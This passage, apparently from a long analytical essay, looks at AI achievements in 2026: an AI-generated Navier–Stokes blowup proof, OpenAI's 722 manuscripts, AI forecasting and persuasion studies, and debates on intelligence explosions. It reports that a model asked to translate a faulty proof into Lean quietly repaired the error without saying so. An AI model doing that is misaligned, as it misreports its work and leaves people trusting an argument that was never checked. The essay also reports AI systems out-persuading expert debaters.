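Two mathematicians at Fudan University have since rewritten the proof for human readers, and they claim no original contribution. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) begins with a vortex that collapses towards a point. If λ is the square root of the time left, the vortex's core has a width proportional to λ, a length proportional to λ^(1−δ) and a speed proportional to λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. The core's energy is roughly its volume times the square of its speed, so it is proportional to λ^(1−3δ). When the time left has fallen by a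 factor of 10,000, the core is 100 times narrower and moves slightly more than 100 times as fast, but has only about a hundredth of the energy.

This vortex does not satisfy the equations on its own, because in a ring around the core it needs a transfer of momentum that nothing in the flow provides. An outside force could provide it, but that force would become infinite too, and the problem requires a smooth one.

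The proof solves this by making the fluid transfer the momentum itself. It adds short, rapid waves, called pulses, to the ring (Lei and Ren, 2026, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*). A pulse pushes fluid back and forth, so its average velocity is zero. But if the fluid moves outward when it is spinning faster than average and inward when it is spinning more slowly, the pulse carries spin outward. In symbols, an outward velocity of *a* cos φ and an extra spin of *b* cos φ both average zero over a full cycle, but their product averages *ab*/2.

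The pulses must also obey the equations. The vortex's shear, the difference in velocity between neighbouring layers of fluid, first amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it. This works only for pulses with certain orientations, so they can carry momentum only in certain directions, and the vortex must have a shape that requires no other directions. The pulses still leave errors, which the proof reduces through repeated corrections. The remaining error shrinks faster than any power of λ. This error is the outside force, and it stays smooth even at the moment the speed becomes infinite.

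### Where the idea came from

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits much of the strategy to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most of the field relied on computer simulations, they built flows by hand from infinitely many layers that are each smooth but together produce a singularity. The outside forces acting on their flows were not smooth enough for the Clay problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official statement, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

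A second team was close behind. About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had also used AI, announced a singularity with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI or its agents knew more about their approach than the company admits. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Either way, the problem was ready to be solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this Millennium Problem to be the next to be solved.

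The proof does more than fill the gaps in the Spanish method. Lei and Ren explain that the layered constructions amplify ever finer ripples, each helping to amplify the next, whereas OpenAI's pulses add momentum to a vortex that is already collapsing. The approaches share the plan of making the errors small and smooth enough to serve as the outside force.

The pulses also build on earlier work. Convex integration, a technique that Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi brought to fluid equations, uses rapid oscillations whose average effect supplies something missing from a flow. Other researchers had worked out how short waves grow on a moving fluid, and one of the proof's conditions on its vortex matches an instability condition that Sidney Leibovich and Keith Stewartson published decades earlier. The new part is that the vortex determines how the pulses must grow and fade, whereas convex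 integration lets mathematicians choose their oscillations much more freely.

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, but the resemblance does not prove that they took these ideas from the literature. Still, nothing in Lei and Ren's account looks like a basic concept that human mathematicians lacked. The proof combines methods from several specialities in a new and very difficult way, which is the kind of discovery the broad-expert account predicts. A few specialists in fluids may well have known all of these methods.

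People also steered the work. OpenAI assigned the versions of the problem, including the one that allows an outside force, to different groups of agents. After an early success with the Euler equations, its researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them the Euler proof. They used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and notes that the paper itself acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

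### The Euler proof

The early success may be the more original result. OpenAI's singularity for the Euler equations needs no outside force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's. In *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*, Zheng (2026) explains how the proof works without one.

The proof starts with a smooth flow and adds a fine ripple. The flow carries the ripple along, stretching and amplifying it until it is steep enough to do the same to a much finer ripple. A formula with finitely many terms describes each ripple approximately. Earlier constructions treated the remaining error as an outside force. This proof makes the error small enough for a further correction to remove completely, so every stage is an exact solution of the equations.

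The ripples must all be present from the start, because without a force nothing can add them later. The proof therefore calculates each ripple's initial form and adds these forms together. They shrink so fast from one to the next that their sum is smooth. If the flow that starts from this sum stayed smooth for the whole period, it would have to stay close to the successive stages, whose velocity gradients grow without limit. No smooth flow can do that, so the flow must break down, although the proof does not show exactly when or where.

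This extends the layered method in a way its inventors had not managed, and other researchers have already used it. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), a paper on fluids in porous materials, describes the Euler proof as its "direct methodological precedent". A method that others can apply to new equations is closer to a new concept than a single answer is, but people can evidently learn it.

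### The outside force as a loophole

Many specialists would have preferred a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the Clay problem is settled but the most important problem is not. The official problem statement allows a force, and Córdoba points out that all known fluids are subject to one. But the force in OpenAI's proof is nothing like gravity, because it is chosen to be whatever makes the equations balance.

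Soon afterwards, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that a construction of this type cannot work without such a contrived force. Their argument uses analytic functions, whose values in one small region determine their values everywhere nearby. In OpenAI's flow, the core is perfectly symmetrical about its axis, but the pulses around it are not. If the force were zero, or itself analytic, the flow would be analytic at each moment before the singularity. The core's symmetry would then extend to the surrounding fluid, so the pulses could not exist, and they also show that a symmetrical flow of this kind does not form a singularity.

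Their theorem covers only flows that share two features with OpenAI's, so it does not rule out a singularity of some other design. The agents did the task exactly as written and found the easier way to satisfy it, which is not a sign of deeper insight into fluids. Three human mathematicians understood the construction well enough within two weeks to prove something new about its limits.

### Whether mathematicians understand the proof

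At first, hardly anyone could read the proof. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it was not written for humans. He complained that the paper doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine, or how its ideas fit together. Lei and Ren have since corrected many of these faults of exposition in two papers that are together much longer than the original. The proof was hard to read mostly because it was badly written, and bad writing isn't evidence of concepts beyond human reach.

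Mathematicians accept the result because OpenAI also published a version in Lean, which GPT-6 Astra produced in 17 hours. But in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof and the written proof are not the same argument. For example, one step in the paper uses four extra derivatives to control a function, while the corresponding step in Lean needs five. Elsewhere, both an estimate and the reasoning behind it differ. The Lean proof therefore shows that the theorem is true, but not that every argument in the paper is correct.

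Bastounis and colleagues do not claim to have found a mistake in the written proof. In their simplest example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a faulty proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model fixed the error without saying so and returned a correct proof of its own. Someone who then studied the original proof would be learning from an argument that no computer had checked.

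Other mathematicians have begun to use the theorem without waiting for a better explanation. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) use OpenAI's solution as a building block to show that, for any given smooth flow, a small change in the outside force can produce a flow that has the same starting velocity but breaks down, if the size of the change is measured in a suitable way.

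### How much the scale of the search mattered

The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had around 10,000 agents and finished in about 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they put in about 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. They sent one another 2.7 million messages. NPR puts the cost of the computation at roughly $6 million to $10 million, based on the price of OpenAI's best public model. No mathematician could arrange for that much work in four days at any price. The group is very close to Amodei's country of geniuses, and its proof shows that a large group of agents can cooperate on a problem for days, despite the poor results of the smaller teams discussed earlier.

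However, it is unclear how much the number of agents mattered, since OpenAI reports no attempt at the same problem with fewer. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler proof for about 50 hours. Their combined time was only about two and a half working years, far less than human experts had spent on the Euler equations. Either the agents were better than most experts at choosing what to try, or they were lucky to start just after the right methods appeared, or both.

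On 6 October OpenAI released many more results from the same model, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that an average result took the equivalent of only about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, so the searches were not vast, at least individually.

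The model failed on most of the problems it was given. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9% of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to publish the failures too. They might show whether the model fails at problems that seem to need a new idea and succeeds at those that need only a clever combination of old ones.

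### What has survived checking

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. A few withdrawals from a collection this large is a decent record for unrefereed work, though reading the whole collection will take years.

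Mathematicians disagree about the quality of the manuscripts, which itself seems to vary. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his own favourite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era in mathematics and matters more than the Navier–Stokes proof.

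Lee's colleague is the only person in these reports whose difficulty resembles what the qualitative account predicts. When an expert can't follow a paper on a problem he knows well, the paper may contain a concept unfamiliar to him, or it may be badly written, which is much more common. The first reactions to the Navier–Stokes proof suggest that it is wiser to wait for someone to rewrite the paper before deciding which explanation is right.

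Several mathematicians suggested that the model had chosen some of the questions itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did choose them, it has begun to do a part of research that tests with fixed questions don't measure.

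A result that contradicted expert opinion on a central question would also be better evidence of independent insight than a proof that everyone expected soon. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one from Claude and one from OpenAI. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no method can solve every logic puzzle of a certain standard type without a search that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Most computer scientists believe it, and much of what they say about the difficulty of other problems depends on it. A correct refutation might contain a way of searching that no human had imagined. But many candidate refutations of famous conjectures have failed, so these deserve little weight until experts confirm one.

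### The disputed enzyme discovery

In biology, it can be hard to tell even whether the AI came up with the idea. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) reports the company's announcement on 23 September. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

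If the group is right, people had done much of the work before Claude contributed, and the discovery isn't evidence that Claude can form a biological concept that humans lack. Claude might still have added something useful, such as a connection the group had missed. To find out, outsiders would need to compare what the group told Claude, and when, with what Anthropic announced. Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI is hard to assess for the same reason. Lean can confirm a proof is correct, and a laboratory can confirm an enzyme works, but neither check shows who had the idea.

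## How much better than the best humans any system could be

An AI can outdo the best humans only at tasks where those humans could still improve. They can't improve at noughts and crosses, because two players who make no mistakes always draw. A careful child can learn to make no mistakes, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child.

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, but chess has plenty. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, measures it in pawns. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, starting the machine one pawn down would have put the human back ahead. Alexander puts the necessary handicap at about 2.4 pawns today. The best humans must be at least that far from perfect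 play, and nobody knows how much further.

If people are already close to the best possible performance at most important tasks, no AI could solve many problems that we can't, and a broad expert's main advantage would be that it is cheaper and faster. If there is much room for improvement, advanced AI could still be either a broad expert or qualitatively smarter than humans, because it might surpass us through a new kind of thought or just by doing more of what experts do.

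### The claim that people are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess is unusual and that there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform people. At other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves. They think human performance is already close to that limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their two concrete predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

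Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate should be about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. As a summary of *AI as Normal Technology* explains, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors before technology because they have better tools and more knowledge, although their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, not with people alone. AI can hardly win that comparison, since a person who uses an AI can match it by copying its answer, even if the person contributes nothing. The two predictions are more informative because they allow the humans only simple tools.

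Their later statements depend less on how far AI could surpass the best humans. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presents their view as a claim about how AI affects the world, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy it rather than when developers build it. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), a joint statement with forecasters who expect much faster change, accepts that AI will probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028, but expects it to fail at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor adds that even a capable system gains real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions. All of these claims could be true even if AI became far better than humans at forecasting.

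Critics have focused on the stronger claim. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the thesis, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". *AI is not normal technology* treats Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

### What sets the limit on a forecast

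Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The second term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero if *q* equals *p*. The first term remains however good the forecaster is. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. The best possible forecast is 0.7, with an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. A forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points can therefore improve by only 0.01, which is the sort of case Narayanan and Kapoor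 have in mind.

But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a detailed local poll would show that the candidate's chance is 90% in half of such elections and 50% in the other half. A forecaster who reads the poll can expect a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when the chance is 90% and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when it is 50%, an average of 0.17. Perfect judgement lowered the score from 0.22 to 0.21, and better information lowers the best possible expected score by another 0.04.

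Whether a forecasting error can be reduced depends on what facts the forecaster has. Some events are unpredictable for anyone, but much of what looks random to a human analyst may be predictable from documents the analyst had no time to read. A broad expert would gain its advantage by finding and reading such material. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's judgement is generally worse than humans' but that it has an enormous advantage in research, and can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans. Mantic, a British competitor, gives its AI paywalled data, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats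 some of the best human forecasters*.

### AI against the best forecasters

The fairest comparison so far comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that set a team of its ten professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems in early 2026. The two teams answered the same 99 questions, and the AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the AI team did better, it was often by a wider margin. Nine of the ten professionals had a higher total score than any single AI system.

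In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

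Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems may be copying the markets. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. If the best systems work this way, they will match the crowd, but we will learn little from that about how far a system could surpass the best humans. The company adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus's professional forecasters are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and that no AI laboratory has accepted its invitation to a proper contest.

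In the summer of 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and machines. Humans had taken the first two places in the spring, and Preseen's system had come third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 5 September AI systems finished first, second and fifth. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Preseen's system was 40th at one point in the summer and ended outside the top five.

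None of these results refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* teams of trained humans. AI has roughly matched such a team and beaten individuals in one short contest. But the AI team gained nearly 19 points in about a year, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level unless the limit happens to be there. If it stops there over the next year or two, their view will look much stronger.

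These contests also cover a narrow kind of question. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) says AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Policymakers more often need conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year earlier, it did significantly worse, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

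### How much room forecasting has left

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks the limit is near. In the study, markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. If thousands of people with money at stake could improve so little on simple models, perhaps little improvement was possible.

Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, using salary caps and draft systems to keep the teams equal. In the football data, the market's Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50%. On Metaculus's questions, which are mostly about world affairs, the professionals' score is 0.13 better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the professionals must score about 0.12. A perfect score is 0, so no forecaster could beat them by more than about 0.12, and the dispute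 is over how much of that a better forecaster could gain.

Alexander makes three guesses about how well the best possible AI could forecast, each assuming that its lead over people will be as large as some earlier improvement, such as the lead of chess programs over human champions. If a market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, he estimates that this AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, its expected Brier score on questions the market puts at 50% would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25 (lower is better). As he admits, the guesses rely on rough conversions between scales, but they suggest that AI could be clearly better than any human and still be very far from perfect foresight.

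Even a small lead can be worth a lot in a competition. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. An AI can look for mistaken prices in hundreds of markets each week while a person studies a few, so it can make such gains without forecasting any one question better than a top human. These gains are limited because each bet corrects the price that made it profitable.

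In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves also argues that Alexander gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit, even if they are right about irreducible error in forecasting. That seems correct, because forecasters have to predict whatever happens, including accidents, while engineers can choose designs that work despite accidents. An AI that was no better than us at predicting elections might still be much better at designing drugs.

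### Persuasion

The second prediction has fared worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

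The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI moved it a further 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points afterwards.

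The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. It also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds, though the number of accurate claims alone predicted success less well. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. But word for word, the AI was no better than a very good human, and its advantage came from quantity, as the broad-expert account would predict.

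In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. Giving away a small windfall is barely against a person's interests in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant. A fairer test of their claim would ask people to do something they would regret, which would be hard to do ethically.

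The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which prevented the debaters from using prepared paragraphs. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows humans "simple automated tools". A team of debaters with a library of prepared paragraphs would have some of those tools, and might have closed much of the gap. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained person working alone is near the limit, because none of the 318 separate estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average.

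Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. They could not detect the effect on donations after about four and a half months. All the conversations were by text and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a face-to-face salesperson might do better than the humans in the experiment.

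### Limits on every mind

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply to any mind. Most are either very distant or narrower than they sound.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature, so one joule can erase more than 10^20 bits. Current AI chips do on the order of 10^12 arithmetic operations per joule. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, chips could become 100,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit. The speed of light is a tighter constraint on a mind that is both very fast and very spread out. A signal needs at least 0.067 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, which would seem like about 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

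Chaos limits how far ahead any system can predict, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. If errors double every two days, instruments 1,000 times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly 2^10. The true gain for the weather would be smaller, since errors in small features grow faster. No system, however intelligent, could predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon fifty years from now. But people can often achieve a goal without predicting everything on the way to it. A pilot can land a plane without predicting each gust an hour ahead, by correcting for gusts as they come.

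Computational complexity makes a search through every possible proof hopeless, but it also leaves more room for improvement than one might think. Genewein and colleagues note that its limits often concern the worst case, while approximate methods do well in practice. One example is finding the shortest route through many points. No known method is fast for every set of points, and even 30 points have an astronomical number of possible routes. In 2006, however, a team that included the mathematician William Cook found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. Similarly, despite Turing's result about programs that may never stop, programmers can often prove that a particular program will stop.

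Any system, however intelligent, would also have to wait for experiments to run. This limits how quickly each trial can finish, but a more intelligent system might need fewer trials to find a cure.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Ruling something out requires proving that every way of doing it breaks one of the limits. Such a proof is possible for the rain in Paris, but nobody has one for Alzheimer's disease. Some people reach the age of 100 with healthy minds, so physics evidently permits a brain to last that long, but this doesn't show that any mind could find a treatment that keeps everyone else's brain healthy to that age.

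Theory describes a best possible predictor, the one that AIXI uses. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other predictor makes fewer mistakes on average when simpler environments count for more, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. No computer can run this predictor, so we can't directly measure how much better it would do than human forecasters or doctors with the same evidence. The only way to find out how much better than people a system could predict is to build better systems and see how well they do.

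## Whether self-improvement would produce a different kind of intelligence

People may not have to build all of those better systems themselves. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine could design an even better one, leading to an "explosion" in which people handed the problems of science and technology over to machines. The best-known version of this idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

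This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and its supposed result is called an intelligence explosion. But Good starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything, which means much of the increase in intelligence happens before the explosion begins. If the first advanced AI is only a broad expert, it will design AI about as well as the best human researchers, and it is less obvious what happens next.

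### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts lower down. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be AI as far beyond the smartest human as the smartest human is beyond a mouse.
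4. So there will be AI that far beyond us.

"Soon" means within decades, and each step assumes that no war, ban or lack of interest stops the work.

In support of premise 1, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it too.

Premise 2 depends on how developers reach the human level. Getting better at some methods of making intelligent beings, such as having children, doesn't produce more intelligent ones. Chalmers expects machine learning to be different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The abstraction barrier challenges this premise. If an AI reached the human level by imitating human work, more of the same training might not take it much higher.

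Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, AI will be more than 100 times as intelligent after 49 generations as it was at the start. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence will level off about 21% above where it began.

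Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence.

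Chalmers offers a second version of his argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. It requires an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and another ability we care about that improves along with it. Whether the second would improve with the first is an open question. An AI that became brilliant at making training cheaper might be no better at neurology, and so no closer to curing Alzheimer's. Chalmers answers that it might still be able to *build* a system that was better at neurology, which seems fair if it can tell which of its designs are better.

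### Faster, higher or different

People who discuss the intelligence explosion often fail to distinguish between three possible results: faster progress, a higher level of ability and a new kind of ability.

Faster progress alone would mean that AI made the discoveries humans would have made anyway, but sooner. Chalmers separates speed from intelligence for this reason. He describes a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which machines design processors and each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time. In calendar time, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. After four years the machines would be infinitely fast, if physics allowed it, but no smarter than when they started.

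A higher level of intelligence would mean more of the abilities that experts already have. Chalmers's argument is about this kind of increase, because each generation of AI in it exceeds its designer on a single scale.

The comparison with a mouse suggests a difference in kind, because a physicist has language and mathematics, which a mouse lacks altogether. A long series of 10% improvements might produce abilities as foreign to us as mathematics is to a mouse, especially if some of the improvements were in working memory, or it might produce an extremely good expert. Chalmers doesn't need to decide between these possibilities, because his conclusion requires only a large difference in degree.

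Self-improvement is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a new kind of ability. If Deutsch is right that no better way of explaining things exists than the one humans have, AI could never find one, however many times it redesigned itself. If he is wrong, human researchers might find a better design without AI's help, though it would probably take longer.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect AI's intelligence to grow by many orders of magnitude after that. He argues that claims of such growth are extraordinary and so need extraordinary evidence. Fast growth in the past is not enough, because fast growth usually stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to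 the growth of the time, implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

Genewein and colleagues accept that in finite systems, growth that seems to be heading for infinity normally slows and follows an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows at what point progress in AI research would start to slow.

Thorstad's best objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research needed for each doubling grew 18-fold. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

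This is right, but the history of computer chips does not show that growth must slow. Chips kept improving on schedule for four decades because companies kept adding researchers. If better AI supplies more research labour, progress will speed up if that labour grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and slow down if the difficulty grows faster. People can try to estimate which will grow faster.

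Thorstad also thinks that a single bottleneck could stop an explosion. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and the other tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. That would still fit a decade of AI research into a year, but Chalmers's argument requires growth that continues for many generations. Physical limits are another obstacle to better hardware, since transistors are only about ten atoms wide, though these limits matter less if AI can improve through software alone.

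His remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

Whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points added to a player's lead multiplies the odds of scoring a point by about ten. A program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Chalmers anticipated this problem and admitted that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. This dependence on scale weakens Thorstad's objection,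 but it weakens the proportionality thesis at least as much, since nobody can say what a "proportionate" increase is without choosing a scale.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes Chalmers's use of Turing as an example. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of AI. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability alone, but Turing's machines could not design anything.

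Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. His argument is therefore strong against predictions of AI a thousand times as intelligent as us, but weak against predictions of a few years of very rapid progress. It barely addresses whether AI could gain a new kind of ability, because nobody knows how much progress that would require. It might take a million-fold increase in computing power, or only one good idea about how to build a memory.

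### A model of the feedback loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson replace the proportionality thesis with something researchers can estimate. They suppose that AI does all AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed. AI can then improve only through software, which means everything except the chips, including network designs, training methods, data and the tools a model uses.

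Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power.

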